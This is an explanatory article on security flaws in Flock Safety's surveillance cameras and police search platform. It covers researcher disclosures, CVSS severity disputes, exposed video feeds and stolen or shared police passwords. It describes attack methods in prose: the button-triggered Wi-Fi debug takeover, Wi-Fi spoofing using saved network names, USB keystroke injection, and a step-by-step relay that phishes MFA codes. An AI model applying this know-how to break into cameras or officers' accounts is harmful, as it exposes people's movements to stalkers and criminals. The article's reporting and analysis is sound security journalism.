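# Security weaknesses in Flock Safety camera systems reported in 2026

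## What Engadget reported in June 2026, and how the camera network works

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that sells networked cameras to American police departments, towns, businesses and homeowners' associations. Most are automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and turn their plates and features into searchable records. Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer, founded the company in 2017 with two former colleagues, after a string of break-ins in the Atlanta area. According to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026), the earliest customers were homeowners' associations, and police contracts came to dominate later. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, describes Flock as the leading vendor of plate readers and cites the company's estimate that its cameras helped with more than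 1 million police investigations in 2025.

On June 28, 2026, the technology news site Engadget published *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, a critical article about the company for general readers. Most of it concerns police misuse, false accusations and contracts that cities struggled to leave, but one part covers security. Engadget reported that at least 70 Flock cameras were open to the internet in December 2025, and anyone who found them through a commercial search engine could watch live video without a password. Many were cameras that follow people, and the footage included children in parks. The plate readers had a different weakness, which let someone standing at one connect to it over Wi-Fi, take control of it and install malware. Engadget also accused Flock of smearing the people who found these flaws, and quoted the company's description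 of them as "activist groups who want to defund the police".

None of the security findings was new in June 2026, as the plate reader flaws and the open video feeds had both been made public in 2025. Engadget also unfairly contrasted Flock with companies that have "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Flock has such a programme, as Castaldo (2026) pointed out in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*. Chris Castaldo became Flock's security chief at the end of 2025 and has written most of its detailed replies. He accepts that the plate reader findings were legitimate, but rates them all as low severity and calls the public claims about them misleading.

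Two people made most of the discoveries Engadget described. Benn Jordan is a musician and YouTuber with no formal background in cybersecurity research. Jon Gaines, a security researcher who works under the name GainSec, found many flaws in several models of Flock's plate readers. The news site 404 Media has broken many of the stories about Flock and checked some of the pair's findings in person. For 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a reporter stood under a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone.

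### Products and scale

Flock's older plate readers, the Falcon and the Sparrow, share one computing platform, so a software flaw in one is likely to affect the other. The Condor is a video camera that can pan, tilt and zoom, and Flock markets it for parks, parking lots and intersections. An operator can steer it or let it run automatically. Flock says in *New AI Video Analytics Features* that the automatic setting finds people and vehicles in view and zooms in on them, but that it captures "fixed points in time, not continuous tracking". 404 Media's reporters, watching the open feeds, saw something closer to tracking when a Condor in Georgia zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him.

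Raven is a microphone unit that detects gunfire and the screech of tyres at street stunts. When it detects either sound, it saves a three-second clip, and it can hold at most 50 seconds of audio, according to Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025). Flock also installs compute boxes in the network, which are processing units separate from its cameras and microphones.

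The best breakdown by product comes from DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against the cameras. Its *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) analysed Flock device records that the security researcher Joshua Michael downloaded in December 2025. It used them to refute a claim popular among the cameras' opponents, that the network was twice as large as Flock had admitted. The claim was based on counting planned and retired devices as working ones.

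| Device | Function | Units in service, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Plate reader | 118,908 |
| Flex and Highway | Variants of the Falcon | 4,730 |
| Wing | Video device | 34,031 |
| Picard | Compute box | 21,817 |
| Raven | Gunshot detector | 15,807 |
| Condor | Pan-tilt-zoom video camera | 13,231 |

Plate readers made up less than 60% of the 214,073 devices in service. The other devices also matter for security, since each is a computer mounted on a pole, and a council that voted for plate readers may not know that it also has microphones.

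Published camera counts differ partly because they measure different things. Engadget reported more than 100,000 plate readers of all makes, the vast majority from Flock. A day later, The Next Web's *Flock’s surveillance cameras are spreading fast across the US* (2026), which drew on Engadget's article, opened by attributing all 100,000 to Flock. In August 2026, Flock said in Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* that it has over 120,000 cameras. That is close to the 123,638 plate readers in the device records, so the company probably left out its video cameras.

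Volunteers have reached similar totals. On August 20, 2026, the crowdsourced map DeFlock listed 133,607 plate readers, about 110,000 of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*. This count is probably low, because Flock does not publish its camera locations and the map includes only cameras that people have reported. Engadget's figure of "over 100,000" was correct but cautious, since Flock alone had passed 100,000 six months earlier.

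Gioino reported in August 2026 that Flock's cameras were in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states and that the company's recurring revenue had passed $500 million a year. Growth then fell short of expectations, and on December 2, 2026, Flock announced layoffs, cutting 391 of 1,409 jobs according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

### The path of one passing car

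When a car passes a Falcon, its motion triggers the camera to take six to 12 frames, according to Flock's description in Jalopnik's *How Do Flock Cameras Work?*. The camera is a small computer running a modified version of Android, Google's phone operating system. According to Castaldo, the chip maker Qualcomm first adapts Android to its processors, and Flock then removes functions that a roadside camera doesn't need, such as text messages. The modified system is still Android, and Engadget noted that Jordan and Gaines got into the plate readers with basic tools that Android developers use every day.

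They gained root access, which is full control over a device's software and files. An attacker with root access to a plate reader can view its data, change how it behaves and search it for passwords. The passwords may be more useful to an attacker than the pictures, because they may include hard-coded credentials. These are passwords or keys that a manufacturer writes into a product's software, often the same ones on every unit, so an attacker who extracts one from a single camera may be able to use it on others.

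In its May 2025 security alert, Flock Safety listed hard-coded credentials among the flaws in its plate readers and gunshot detectors. It rated the danger as low because an attacker would need physical access to a device on a pole and would find little there, since the camera regularly deletes its images and most of the evidence is stored in the cloud. That reasoning is fair for a thief who carries a camera away, but weaker for someone who plants malware on a camera and leaves it running, because the malware could copy each new image before the camera deletes it.

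The company submitted these flaws to the public record of known software and hardware flaws, which gives each one its own number, called a CVE. The number lets different parties be confident that they are discussing the same flaw (CVE Program, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, 2024). It does not measure danger, so security staff use a separate rating from 0 to 10, the CVSS score, which depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw and what the flaw allows. Since October 2026 Flock has had the authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Kapko (2026) reported the change in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*, under a headline asking whether anyone should trust the company with that authority.

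The camera sends its pictures of the car over a cellular connection. Flock encrypts them in transit with TLS, which also protects banking websites, so an eavesdropper should not be able to read them. The greater risk at this stage is that a stranger uses the network to reach the camera itself. Flock Safety (2019) told customers that nobody could connect to its cameras remotely because they had no public internet address. This protection depended on the phone companies. Castaldo wrote that Flock's devices use private cellular networks, but that in 2025 one carrier moved a small number of the video cameras onto the public network that mobile phones use, which exposed their diagnostic pages to the internet. An attacker who can reach cameras this way doesn't need physical access to them and can go through dozens in different states from one location.

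The record of the car then goes to Flock's cloud, the servers the company rents from Amazon to store and search everything its devices collect. According to a summary of the company's data architecture (Flock Safety, 2024), software checks the incoming data, sends real-time alerts, stores the record in databases and deletes it on a scheduled date. The alerts come from comparing plates with police lists, including the FBI's National Crime Information Center, according to the encyclopedia article *Flock Safety*. Officers can search by plate or by description, such as Engadget's example of a green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker.

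An intruder with broad access to the cloud would gain the recent movements of cars in thousands of communities, far more than an intruder who controlled one camera. How far back the records go depends on the customer's contract. The standard has been 30 days, and Flock recommended seven in August 2026, but Gioino found that one contract with the Los Angeles police let the company keep data for five years.

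Flock Safety states in *What Makes a Public Safety Platform Secure?* (2026) that nobody has hacked its cloud platform. That statement doesn't cover attacks on cameras in the street or people who enter the cloud with a real user's password. It is less clear whether it covers the device records that Michael reported getting through an access token he found on Flock's servers. The token needed no login, but the records described Flock's equipment rather than the cars that passed it.

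A detective who wants to find the car logs in to Flock's website. Encryption and the private network don't protect the records at this point, because the system shows them to anyone who logs in as a police officer. The usual safeguard against a stolen password is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app or a small hardware key. US Senator Wyden of Oregon and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Flock offered MFA to police customers but did not require it (Wyden, 2025). Flock also supported MFA codes sent by text message, which criminals can intercept or trick users into handing over. Once logged in with a police password, an attacker can search the records without any technical skill.

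The detective doesn't have to work for the town where the camera is. A police department can share its cameras with one other department, with all departments within a chosen radius, or with its whole state. It can also join the National Lookup Tool, which lets participating agencies across the country search each other's cameras. Wyden reported that about 75 percent of Flock's police customers had joined, and suspected they did so because Flock allows nationwide searches only for agencies that share their own data. Massachusetts police have given about 7,000 agencies and organisations access to their records through Flock's network, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group.

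Because departments share data on this scale, an attacker who wants to follow somebody in Oregon can use a login stolen from a careless officer in another state, provided both departments have joined. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Langley explained that the National Lookup Tool accepts only a complete plate number, so a user cannot search the whole country for red pickup trucks. This limit does little to protect a person whose plate the attacker already knows, as a stalker or former spouse usually does.

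Every search also needs a stated reason, and Flock permanently records both in a log, called the search audit, for each agency whose cameras the search covered. An intruder using an officer's account could pick a plausible reason from the menu, so the log would help only if somebody read it. In Pflugerville, Texas, a town of about 68,000 people, 459 outside agencies searched the local Flock data 1.6 million times in six months, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies*. The city says it had authorised 83 agencies. The numbers came out because a resident filed a public records request.

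## Flaws found inside the plate readers, 2025

Jon Gaines got into his first Flock device late in 2024, while experimenting with its buttons and switches. Over the next year he examined plate readers, gunshot detectors and compute boxes. He reported his first findings to Flock early in 2025, began publishing them in June and collected them in a white paper on November 5. Later that month Benn Jordan demonstrated some of the findings in a YouTube video.

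Gaines and Flock disagree about when he first contacted the company. He remembers early February, while Castaldo dates his email to March. Security researchers usually give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Gaines complained that Flock published a statement about a month and a half before his 90 days ended, without telling him or crediting him. Flock posted its security alert on May 5. Gaines's own first posts date from June 19, according to the links in *CVE-2025-47818 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Ninety days before that was March 21, so Castaldo's date fits Gaines's deadline better, although Gaines may have written in February and sent the details later.

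The number of flaws depends on the version of the white paper. *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, version 1.0 (Gaines, 2025), lists 45 vulnerabilities, 22 of them with CVE numbers. Jordan counted 47 when he recorded his video and said that the paper covered the vast majority. Version 1.2, released on November 11 in *GainSec/anti-crime-ecosystem-research* (Gaines, 2025), has 51 findings, with 22 CVE numbers assigned and eight pending. One bad practice can produce several findings, such as a secret left in each of three apps, so the totals are a poor guide to how many separate ways there were into a camera.

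Jordan's video covers six of the issues, most of which he had reproduced on his own devices. Its description, which TheTVDB's *We Hacked Flock Safety Cameras in under 30 Seconds* (2025) reproduces, links to the white paper and Flock's reply. Castaldo later wrote that the video claimed to have "hacked 80,000 Flock cameras", but Jordan had said that more than 80,000 of the cameras existed and that he and Gaines "got some" and hacked those.

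### How the flaws worked

The demonstration that gave the video its title began with a button on the back of a plate reader. Pressing it in a certain pattern makes the camera start its own Wi-Fi network, and anyone who connects can turn on Android's debugging tools and install software, according to Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* (2025). The wireless mode presumably lets technicians service a camera without opening it. A social media user trying to repeat Gaines's work reported the button pattern. In the video, a Guardian reporter took over a camera with a tool Gaines had written, and spent most of the time waiting for the Wi-Fi to start.

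The button only turns on the network, and a missing login allowed control of the camera. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59403 Detail*, the app that handles the camera feed on Falcons, Sparrows and a compute box called the Bravo lets anyone on the same local or wireless network use administrative functions without a password. One function restarts the device, so an attacker could keep a camera from working by restarting it repeatedly. Another reveals the device's logs. The most serious one starts Android's debugging service without the confirmation a phone would normally require from its owner.

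Developers use debugging tools to run instructions on a device and inspect running programs, and manufacturers normally disable these tools before sale. Gaines found that Flock's own apps were open to debugging too, so an intruder could alter the apps as they ran and go from no access to root access.

According to Jordan, an attacker could send a compromised camera's pictures elsewhere, make the camera imitate a trusted Wi-Fi network to collect passwords, or add it to a group of infected machines that attack other targets. An attacker could also replace or alter images, and Jordan argued that this possibility might weaken plate reader evidence in court. Even if nobody ever tampered with an image, a prosecutor might have to show that the camera that took a particular picture had not been compromised.

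The compute box was even easier to attack for someone standing beside it. Its USB ports were exposed, so an attacker could skip the button and plug in a device costing as little as $5. The box would treat the device as a keyboard, and the device would enter prepared instructions. Flock's gunshot detectors had a related weakness, a debugging connection on the chip with inadequate access control, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-47819* (2025).

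#### Secrets in the software

Flock's apps also contained passwords and keys. AKAOMA's *flocksafety CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists eight CVE entries from autumn 2025, three of them about secrets in apps on the plate readers and the Bravo. One app contained a private encryption key and the password that unlocks it. Another contained a secret for Auth0, a login service, and a third contained a key for Datadog, which companies use to monitor their systems.

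Anyone with a copy of an app can take it apart and read its contents. If a secret leaks, Flock can fix the problem only by cancelling the secret and updating every device that depends on it. How much an attacker could do with a stolen secret depends on its permissions, which the public entries don't specify. Flock assured customers in May that none of the reported flaws affected its cloud, but these entries appeared later, and two of the secrets were for online services.

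The plate readers also shipped with login details for a development Wi-Fi network stored in plain text, according to *CVE-2025-59409* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Jordan tested the consequences by giving his own Wi-Fi network one of the names saved in the cameras. Some cameras joined it and sent their traffic through it when he removed their SIM card or they could not find a cellular signal. Others seemed to prioritise his network even with a SIM card in place. He recorded the traffic from one camera and found login details in plain text.

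That result and Flock's statement that it encrypts what its devices send could both be true, although they seem to conflict. In its May alert, Flock promised encryption for images, audio and the information attached to them, but Jordan found credentials, which that promise didn't cover. A customer reading the alert would still probably have assumed that Flock encrypted everything.

#### Images on the camera

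Jordan and Gaines read the files on their cameras without decrypting anything. Jordan compared what they found with statements on Flock's website that its cameras record vehicles rather than people, that data stay encrypted throughout, and that devices delete data after seven days. When he moved in front of a camera, it photographed him, looked for a plate, found none and stored the picture in a separate folder. It did the same with his hand, so it was apparently reacting to any movement. A camera facing a front door could build up a record of who came and went.

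Both men found images more than seven days old, and Gaines found pictures that a camera had taken inside the factory that assembled it. Jordan treated these as evidence that the cameras don't delete their images as promised. The factory pictures have another possible explanation that is more favorable to Flock, since a camera that never went into service might never have started its normal routine of uploading and deleting.

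INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47824* records that the code on Flock plate readers with software up to version 2.2 was also unencrypted. Reading the code can help an attacker work out where to look for other flaws, though it doesn't by itself give access to a camera.

#### Start-up checks and radio leakage

The Bravo compute box came with Secure Boot switched off. Secure Boot is a start-up check that a device runs only software signed by its maker. The box's bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, was also unlocked, and the box accepted a standard loading tool from the supplier of its circuit board. An attacker with physical access could use any of these weaknesses to replace the software. Malicious code at this level starts before Android, so it is hard to detect from within Android and may survive a reset. The CVE entries for these weaknesses list only the compute box, not the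 plate readers.

Jordan used an antenna and an amplifier to reconstruct a camera's picture from up to six feet away, using the weak radio signals its electronics give off. This required no software flaw, but the picture was poor and had no colour. He considered it the least worrying of the six issues because the equipment is expensive, the work is slow, and an attacker within six feet has easier options.

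In *AI Surveillance*, a Security Ledger podcast from December 29, 2025, Gaines and Jordan linked the weaknesses to cost-driven design, weak controls and outdated software, including an Android version that no longer received security updates. The cost explanation is plausible because several of the flaws are settings suited to a development model that should have been changed before production.

### The severity scores

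Castaldo rated all the findings low severity. The CVE entries for Flock's devices have scores from 2.0 to 9.8. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the CVSS scoring system, classes scores up to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical.

| CVE entry | Device | Flaw | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-47824 | Plate readers | Unencrypted code | 2.0, low |
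| CVE-2025-47818 | Gunshot detector | Hard-coded password | 2.2, low, or 4.6, medium |
| CVE-2025-47819 | Gunshot detector | Open debugging connection | 6.4, medium |
| CVE-2025-59409 | Plate readers | Wi-Fi login details in plain text | 7.5, high |
| CVE-2025-59403 | Plate readers and compute box | Administrative functions without a login | 9.8, critical |

Some websites give misleading figures. AKAOMA lists a total of eight entries for Flock, which leaves out those from June. It shows a score of 0 for all eight, including the one rated 9.8, because its page lacks the score data.

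MITRE, the organisation that manages the CVE register, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) disagreed about the severity of the gunshot detector's password flaw. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-47818* (2025), a copy of the national database's data, lists a score of 2.2 from MITRE and 4.6 from NIST. Both assumed that an attacker must touch the device, but MITRE judged the attack difficult and the loss of information small, while NIST judged the attack easy and the loss total. FIRST's rules give the theft of an administrator's password as an example of a serious loss. NIST's reading is therefore reasonable if this password gives that kind of access, but the entry says only that the password is for "a connection".

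CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the missing login a severity score of 6.5 on October 2, 2025, and raised it to 9.8 on November 24, according to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025). CISA first assumed that an attacker could interfere with a camera to a limited extent but learn nothing from it, then that an attacker could take it over completely. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025), the official record, includes CISA's new inputs without an explanation. The new assessment of the consequences fits the flaw better, since the description had mentioned from the start that an attacker could run software on the device.

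#### What physical access does to a score

Flock's main argument is that an attacker must physically reach a camera, and the CVSS formula shows how much difference that makes. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the score is the sum of two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (data can no longer be trusted) and availability (the device stops working). Each counts as 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The other four terms describe where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether another person must do something (UI). The total is capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth.

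Taking over the camera causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44), or 5.87. The attack is simple (0.77), requires no privileges (0.85) and needs no action from anyone else (0.85). If the attacker can work across a network, the attack vector value is 0.85 and the exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The two scores add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Rounded to one decimal place, the impact and exploitability scores match the 5.9 and 3.9 in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-59403* (2025).

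Changing only the attacker's position gives the following scores:

| Attacker's position | AV | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a wider network | 0.85 | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8, critical |
| Within Wi-Fi range or on the same local network | 0.62 | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8, high |
| Touching the device | 0.20 | 0.91 | 5.87 | 6.8, medium |

Physical access therefore takes three points off the score, but no change to the attack could make a takeover a low-severity flaw, because the impact alone is worth 5.87. Even if the attack were also complex, required an administrator's privileges and depended on another person's help, the score would still be 6.0. The open debugging connection in the gunshot detector, which involves physical access, high complexity and total loss, has a score of 6.4.

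CISA's score of 9.8 is probably too high for the flaw as described. According to the NVD entry, the attacker is on the camera's local or wireless network, which FIRST's rules class as "adjacent", giving a score of 8.8. CISA's score would be right if an attacker could reach the same functions from further away, such as from another device on the private cellular network, but the entry includes no such route. Scoring the flaw at 6.8 because somebody has to press a button first also conflicts with FIRST's rules. Under those rules, a flaw that depends on a particular configuration is scored as if that configuration were in place, so the score should assume that the camera's Wi-Fi is already on.

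The choice of attacker matters far more here than any imprecision in the formula. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula's results with the judgement of 12 experts who maintain the system. The scores differed from a scale consistent with the experts' views by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

Mell and colleagues also note that these base scores leave out where and how a device is used. FIRST has a separate "environmental" score for that, and Flock's point about poles belongs there. A police department that worried only about attackers who touch its cameras could change that input and get a score of 6.8.

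Some evidence supports Flock's view that the practical risk is small. OpenCVE lists a 3% probability of exploitation for the missing login, which it classes as low, and the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used does not include it. A severity score measures how bad an attack could be, and Castaldo may have been thinking of how likely one is. But he wrote that the findings were "all of low severity" and that the risk to customers or their data was near zero, and he named no scale for either. *Trust Me, Bro*, H.C. van Pelt's hostile point-by-point review of Castaldo's post, makes the same objection.

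### Whether an attacker must touch the camera

Flock Safety (2025) replied to the white paper the next day, saying that exploiting any of the flaws would require both physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". The company told customers that they did not need to do anything, because Flock owns and maintains the devices.

The point about knowledge is weak because an expert needs that knowledge only once, to find a flaw, and can then build it into a tool for others. Jordan said that even a novice could take full control of a camera with the tool Gaines had written. For much the same reason, analysts following FIRST's rules should assume that an attacker already knows the target well.

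The need for physical access is a better defence. The cameras hang on poles, about seven feet up by Jordan's estimate, and an attacker has to press the button on each one before doing the rest from the ground over Wi-Fi. Attacking hundreds of cameras this way is slow, and the attacker risks being seen. The need to reach the button would do less to stop someone interested in one particular street.

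Flock's statement that every flaw requires physical access was too broad. It holds for the exposed ports and for the start-up flaws in the compute box, but in Jordan's test with the saved network names, some of his cameras joined his network without anyone pressing a button. An attacker would need to be nearby and know one of the names, but the names are in the cameras' software. This would put the attacker and the camera on the same wireless network, which is all the NVD entry requires for using the functions without a login. In principle, somebody could take over a camera without touching it. Jordan showed the parts of this attack on cameras in his possession and did not try it on one in the street, which would have been a crime.

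### What Flock already knew

According to Castaldo, Flock's security team had already discovered everything in Gaines's email, and had either fixed it or scheduled the work for the rest of 2025. But in its May 2025 alert, Flock Safety wrote that its team "was recently alerted" to the flaws, analysed them "upon notification" and then submitted them to the CVE register. The company did not mention having found them earlier. Both accounts could be true, since companies often receive reports of problems they already know about, but Castaldo offered no dated record to support his.

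Castaldo's description of the March email also doesn't establish that Flock knew about all of the flaws, though the company may have. Gaines remembers that his first report contained either seven or 12 flaws, and the white paper had 45. MITRE reserved the CVE number for the missing login on September 15, 2025, about half a year after the email. The person who discovered the button pattern was repeating work that Gaines had already disclosed, so that discovery probably came after the email too.

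If Flock knew about the flaws, it had chosen to leave some of them in cameras on the street. The May alert said the company had "not at this time determined a need to remediate devices currently deployed". Flock promised over-the-air software updates and better factory settings for new devices "starting today". Gaines said Flock never confirmed to him that it had fixed anything.

Van Pelt is wrong to say that Flock told nobody about the flaws until November 2025. The NVD entry for the gunshot detector links to Flock's alert, and that entry was last changed on October 24. His point about direct warnings is stronger. He reports that the Iowa Department of Public Safety, a Flock customer that also oversees the FBI's data security rules in its state, confirmed that it had received no notice from the company. A police department could easily miss a post on a corporate blog, and it could not have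 judged the risk from flaws it had never heard of.

Castaldo and Gaines also give different accounts of Flock's bug bounty programme. Castaldo wrote that Gaines declined to take part in an "ethical" process, although Flock still offered to review his findings in good faith. Gaines said he would have had to accept a non-disclosure agreement before learning more about the offer. His refusal is understandable, because such an agreement may prevent a researcher from warning the public even if the company neither pays nor fixes the flaw. In August 2026 Flock announced new ways to report vulnerabilities, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*.

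### Where the test cameras came from

Castaldo also objected that Gaines had "illicitly acquired" a plate reader that Flock had never properly configured or deployed to a customer. A camera normally downloads updates when it registers with Flock's cloud, but he said this one had not because Gaines kept it from connecting. He argued that the updates would have made most of the findings moot.

According to the white paper, the devices came from "secondary marketplaces". Jordan said that, to the best of his knowledge, he and Gaines had acquired all of theirs legally. Flock has some reason for suspicion, because it keeps ownership of the cameras its customers use, and it is unclear how a second-hand seller could get one with the company's consent. But that doesn't show that the buyer broke the law. Castaldo called the purchase illegal without saying how Gaines got the camera or which law he had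 broken. Van Pelt answered that there is nothing illegal about buying hardware, which is also too simple, because the legality depends on what the seller had a right to sell. The dispute doesn't affect the flaws themselves, and neither side has published a receipt or theft report that would settle it.

Whether the camera was typical matters more. Castaldo's explanation concerns a single plate reader, but Gaines also tested gunshot detectors and compute boxes, and Jordan repeated his work on several devices from different sources. Jordan's devices behaved alike in most respects, although they did not all join his Wi-Fi network in the same way. He acknowledged that all the devices he and Gaines tested might differ from those in service, but said he had no idea why they would. One innocent reason would be that second-hand dealers might mostly have unused stock with old software, which fits the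 factory pictures on Gaines's camera.

Keeping the cameras offline limited the research, but the researchers had a good reason for it. Jordan said he had never knowingly accessed a Flock server, and registering a second-hand camera with Flock's cloud would have required it. Castaldo pointed out that hacking Flock would be a federal crime.

Flock's statements also make it unlikely that updates had fixed everything by then. Castaldo wrote that some fixes were still scheduled for later in 2025 when Gaines's email arrived, and in May the company saw no need to repair cameras already in use. In November it said it would continue to fix the findings through "a combination of hardware and software updates", so software updates alone may not be able to remove some of the flaws. A fair test would have required software from a camera in service, and none was publicly known until September 2026.

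## Stolen and shared police passwords, from November 2025

Someone with a police officer's Flock password can remotely search the records of thousands of cameras, while someone who takes over a single plate reader gets data only on the cars that pass it. Most of that wider access comes from the National Lookup Tool, which about 75% of Flock's police customers had joined by August 2025. That would be about 3,750 of roughly 5,000 departments, though the share of cameras covered may be higher or lower because departments differ so much in size.

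Police use Flock to search cameras in other states. 404 Media examined a log from Ball State University in Indiana, which has its own Flock contract, and found that Florida's wildlife police had run 38 searches there with "immigration" as the reason. An intruder using one of those police accounts could have searched the university's cameras too.

### The letter to the Federal Trade Commission

On November 3, 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, both Democrats, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, to investigate Flock. In their letter (Senator Ron Wyden's office, 2025), they complained that Flock left multi-factor authentication (MFA) optional, as the company had confirmed to Congress in October, and still accepted text-message codes.

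The lawmakers' evidence of stolen passwords came from two places. Congressional staff found passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts by searching a public tool run by Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company that tracks infostealers, which are malware that copies the passwords saved on an infected computer. Benn Jordan gave the lawmakers a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum where someone appeared to be selling Flock accounts. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* had separately reported that infostealer data contained several government users' Flock logins.

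The Hudson Rock data is good evidence that criminals had copied Flock passwords. The theft took place on customers' computers rather than on Flock's servers. The lawmakers did not report that anyone had used one of the 35 passwords to log in or search for a car. Some of the passwords may have been out of date or belonged to accounts with MFA switched on. Some may have belonged to businesses or homeowners' associations, which are also Flock customers, rather than to police. The forum screenshot is weaker evidence, because a seller can advertise accounts that don't work or don't exist.

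The letter supports only the theft of passwords, but the press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Krishnamoorthi Urge FTC to Investigate Surveillance Tech Company*, said that 35 accounts "were stolen". Smalley repeated the claim in *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity practices*.

Flock Safety responded to the suggestion of foreign spying in *Security Claims & Facts*, an undated sheet of answers to its critics. The company wrote that there is "zero evidence" that foreign actors have ever had access to its system. That may be correct, but such evidence would be hard to find, because in Flock's log a search with a stolen password looks like a search by the officer it was stolen from.

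### Police logins used by federal agents

The confirmed cases of people searching Flock with someone else's password involve federal agents rather than criminals. In one case, in late January 2025, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agent used the login of a detective in Palos Heights, a Chicago suburb, to look for someone suspected of an "immigration violation", according to 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras*. The investigative outlet Unraveled first reported the search on August 11, 2025, after obtaining group chats about it through a public records request.

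A police audit in Oak Park, another Chicago suburb, had probably turned up the same activity weeks earlier. Oak Park's police chief reported in a memo, *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (Johnson, 2025), that the Palos Heights department ran 28 searches on January 27 and 28 and gave the reason as "immigrations violation". Illinois law forbids plate reader users from sharing data to investigate or detain people over their immigration status. Johnson attributed the searches to the Palos Heights police and did not mention the DEA. An auditor who sees only the name on an account cannot tell that a federal agent is using it.

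404 Media reported that the agent searched without the detective's knowledge. According to Wyden and Krishnamoorthi, the detective confirmed that members of his DEA task force commonly used his login. Both can be true if he let colleagues use the account but did not know about these particular searches. The lawmakers also wrote of "numerous federal agents" using other people's passwords. That claim seems to rest largely on the detective's remark, since the published details of the Palos Heights searches concern one agent.

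The Palos Heights department had not turned on MFA at the time. In a July 9, 2025 memo that the lawmakers cited, its deputy chief wrote that the department turned it on only after a 404 Media reporter identified the password sharing. The detective's password has since been changed.

A larger case came to light in Louisville, Kentucky, where police oversee nearly 200 Flock plate readers. The Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting found in public records 150 suspicious searches under one detective's account in February and March 2025. The stated reason was "Immigration" for 27 searches and "ERO", the deportation branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for the other 123. WKMS's *A DEA agent used Louisville's Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025) reports that the police department opened an internal investigation and announced the result on December 30, 2025. The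 detective had given his password to a DEA agent before 2025 for joint drug trafficking cases, and the agent later used it for immigration searches without telling him.

The detective's lawyer told WDRB that his client had agreed only to criminal investigations and could not have foreseen that the federal government would bring the DEA into immigration enforcement. The DEA said its agent hadn't known that the searches broke city policy. A Louisville ordinance strictly limits police help with immigration enforcement. Once the detective had shared his password, he could not control how the agent used it, and the agent's orders changed. The department suspended the detective for two days without pay and a lieutenant for five, and demoted an assistant chief who had withheld information from the chief. It also began requiring a second login step for Flock.

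Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argued that compulsory MFA would have prevented this kind of sharing, because an officer would have to approve each login from a new computer. This is only partly right, because an officer who wants to help a colleague can approve the login or read out the code over the phone. The Louisville detective might well have done so for a drug case. If the system requires approval only for new computers, the agent could then have kept logging in from the same one. With MFA, the detective would have known that somebody was logging in, but not what they were searching for.

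A login check also cannot stop an officer from running a search personally as a favour. In an October 2025 letter to Flock, Senator Ron Wyden's office described several cases in which local police gave federal agents their passwords and several in which they ran immigration searches for them.

### How MFA can be phished

Any form of MFA makes a password from an infostealer much less useful, because the thief lacks the second proof. Ordinary MFA protects less well against phishing, in which an attacker tricks somebody into logging in to a fake website. An attack on a police account protected by a six-digit code could go like this:

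1. The officer gets a message that seems to come from Flock and follows its link to a copy of the login page.
2. The officer types in a username and password, and the attacker's server immediately enters them on the real site.
3. The real site asks for a code, so the fake page asks for one too.
4. The officer types the code, the attacker's server passes it on before it expires, and the real site lets the attacker in.

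The method works whether the code comes by text message or from an app, because the real site accepts the code no matter who enters it. A criminal can also intercept text messages by persuading a phone company to move the officer's number to another SIM card.

Phishing-resistant MFA replaces the code with a signature from the officer's device. The officer registers a small hardware key, or a compatible phone or computer, which creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys for Flock's web address. The device keeps the private key, and Flock stores the public one. At each login, the real site sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and Flock checks the signature with the public key.

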